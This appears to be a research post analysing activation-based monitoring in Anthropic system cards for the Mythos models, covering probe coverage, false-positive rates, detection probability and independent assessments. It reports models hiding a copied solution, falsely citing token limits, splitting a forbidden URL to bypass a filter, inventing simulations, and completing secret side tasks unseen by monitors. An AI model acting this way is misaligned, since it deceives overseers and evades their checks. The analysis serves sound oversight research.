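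Anthropic comes closest to giving a false-positive rate for evaluation awareness. For Mythos Preview, the researchers read the verbalizer's description at the colon that opens each of the model's turns. In simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 coding transcripts from internal use, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. If all seven were errors, the false-positive rate would be about 0.26%, though with so few cases the true rate could be around twice that.

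Anthropic warns that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false readings. Recall is unknown, since nobody has an independent record of when the model suspected a test. A contrastive probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Without known cases, the researchers could not directly tell which missed more.

### How the method changed in later models

Anthropic continued this kind of monitoring with Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring. The May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 again includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations.

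Anthropic monitored transcripts much more broadly for Mythos 5 than the April card describes. It ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training instead of sampling at intervals. The probes covered dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions, evaluation awareness and other concerns. An automated investigator built on Claude then used a Natural Language Autoencoder to examine the transcripts that looked most concerning, along with misaligned transcripts from other sources. Anthropic doesn't say which layers the probes read, and it gives less detail than in the April card about which parts of the model it monitored.

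A probe for feeling bored flagged a transcript in which a coding agent found a finished solution in its repository's history, used it, and presented the result without mentioning the source. Anthropic calls this unexpected. The episode supports keeping some probes with no obvious connection to danger. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reward-hacking probe also fired, which would be more informative.

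In other flagged transcripts, the autoencoder's descriptions differed from what the model wrote. An "instruction violation" probe flagged a search that was supposed to be exhaustive but ended after one tool call. The descriptions referred to running out of tokens, although a counter showed 2.43 million remaining. In a behavioural audit, the model split a forbidden web address into fragments to get past a filter. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was checking whether the network was reachable, but the descriptions referred to a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic treats such descriptions as associations in the model's activations, not as reliable reports of its thoughts.

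In September, the published use of internal evidence was narrower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator that examined transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. It looked for places where the model's internal representations went beyond or differed from what the model had written. All the activations it used came from an early snapshot. In one case, the model claimed to have run simulations of a game although it had no tool for running code, and the descriptions of its activations referred to an invented experiment.

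This procedure is useful for learning why a model behaved badly, but less useful for finding hidden processes, because a transcript that looks harmless from the outside never reaches the investigator. The section on internals also doesn't mention running probes over the training transcripts, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still did this, as it had for Mythos 5. The ten patterns the section reports were consistent with earlier models, and Anthropic did not consider them signs of significant misalignment. That conclusion applies to flagged transcripts from an early version of the model.

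Developers have more reason than before to look inside these models. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks, which Anthropic calls weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In one test, the model was instructed to complete a harmful side task without alarming a text monitor. It succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor had no access to its reasoning and in 16–17% when the monitor did, so access to the reasoning prevented about a third of the successes.

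*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system card's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the monitoring pipelines for Mythos Preview and its successors, where Claude sorts or investigates transcripts of Claude, sometimes using descriptions written by a further-trained copy of the model. People check the final groups, but they can't correct a mistake that removed a transcript earlier. Reviewing a random sample of the discarded transcripts would help measure that risk.

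### Coverage of traffic and coverage of internals

Traffic coverage is the share of conversations or agent runs that a monitor checks. It is separate from the share of the model's layers and features that the monitor reads. The Gemini probes read one layer, but an operator could run them on every request. Monitoring of Mythos 5 covered every transcript in most of its post-training, but this doesn't mean it covered customers' conversations.

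Suppose an unsafe process occurs in n transcripts. The monitor reads a random share s of all transcripts and registers each unsafe case it reads with probability d. If misses are independent,

P(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ

With 100 unsafe transcripts, a 1% sample and d = 50%, the chance of at least one alarm is about 39%. Reading all the traffic raises it to almost 100%. But as with repeated tests, reading more traffic can't reveal a process that never shows up in the monitored layers and features.

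Sampling is riskier if a model can deliberately misbehave very rarely. Anthropic tested this ability by asking models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, Mythos Preview never took the action when it had to produce its own randomness with no suggested method. It took the action twice when the prompt contained a random identifier, and 18 times when the prompt suggested a working method. This is some reassurance for developers who monitor a sample, but the test doesn't cover behaviour that is rare because the situation that triggers it is rare.

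Outsiders can't check most of these details from a system card. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. It recommends that they examine whether monitors cover consequential agent activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff handle the flags properly.

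A monitor that runs on nearly all agent activity could do well on the first of these criteria even if it read only one layer or only the text. Testing whether it flags harmful behaviour would expose some gaps, but only for the kinds of behaviour the evaluators try. For activation monitors, evaluators would also need to ask which layers, token positions and properties the monitor reads. They can't record activations on new inputs without access to the running model.

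Two early assessments show the promise and limits of the idea. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues don't present either assessment as a test of which internal features a monitor covers.

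The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months, each stating its scope and main limitations. Such a report could list the monitored layers and features, or give the security reasons for withholding them.

### What the cards disclose

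The table covers the sections on model internals in three of Anthropic's cards. None of them gives a recall figure for the monitoring. The April card comes closest to following the advice to state how much of a model was examined, because it gives the approximate depth of the dictionary's layer, but it omits the number of tracked features. Anthropic could estimate recall without revealing much about its methods by taking misconduct that it found through other means and reporting what share the probes had flagged. That estimate would not account for misconduct that no method has found.

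| Item | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Dictionary: one, about two-thirds through; verbalizer: no information | No information | No information |
| Features | Several named concepts; no total | Several named areas of concern; no total | No fixed list; written descriptions of activations |
| Selection method | Contrastive pairs, plus features noticed in transcripts | Areas of concern chosen in advance | Search for differences between internals and text |
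| Transcripts examined | Periodic sample of unknown size | Every transcript in most of post-training | Transcripts already flagged for behaviour, mostly from an early snapshot |
| Recall on known cases | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| False-positive rate | No overall figure; at most about 0.3% for evaluation awareness in one sample of ordinary coding turns | No figure for the probes | No figure |
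| Scope of negative findings | No concerning features during one database search; no grader-awareness feature found in one episode | No egregious increase in misaligned tendencies when suppressing grader awareness in a different version of the model | No sign of significant misalignment in the patterns found among flagged transcripts |
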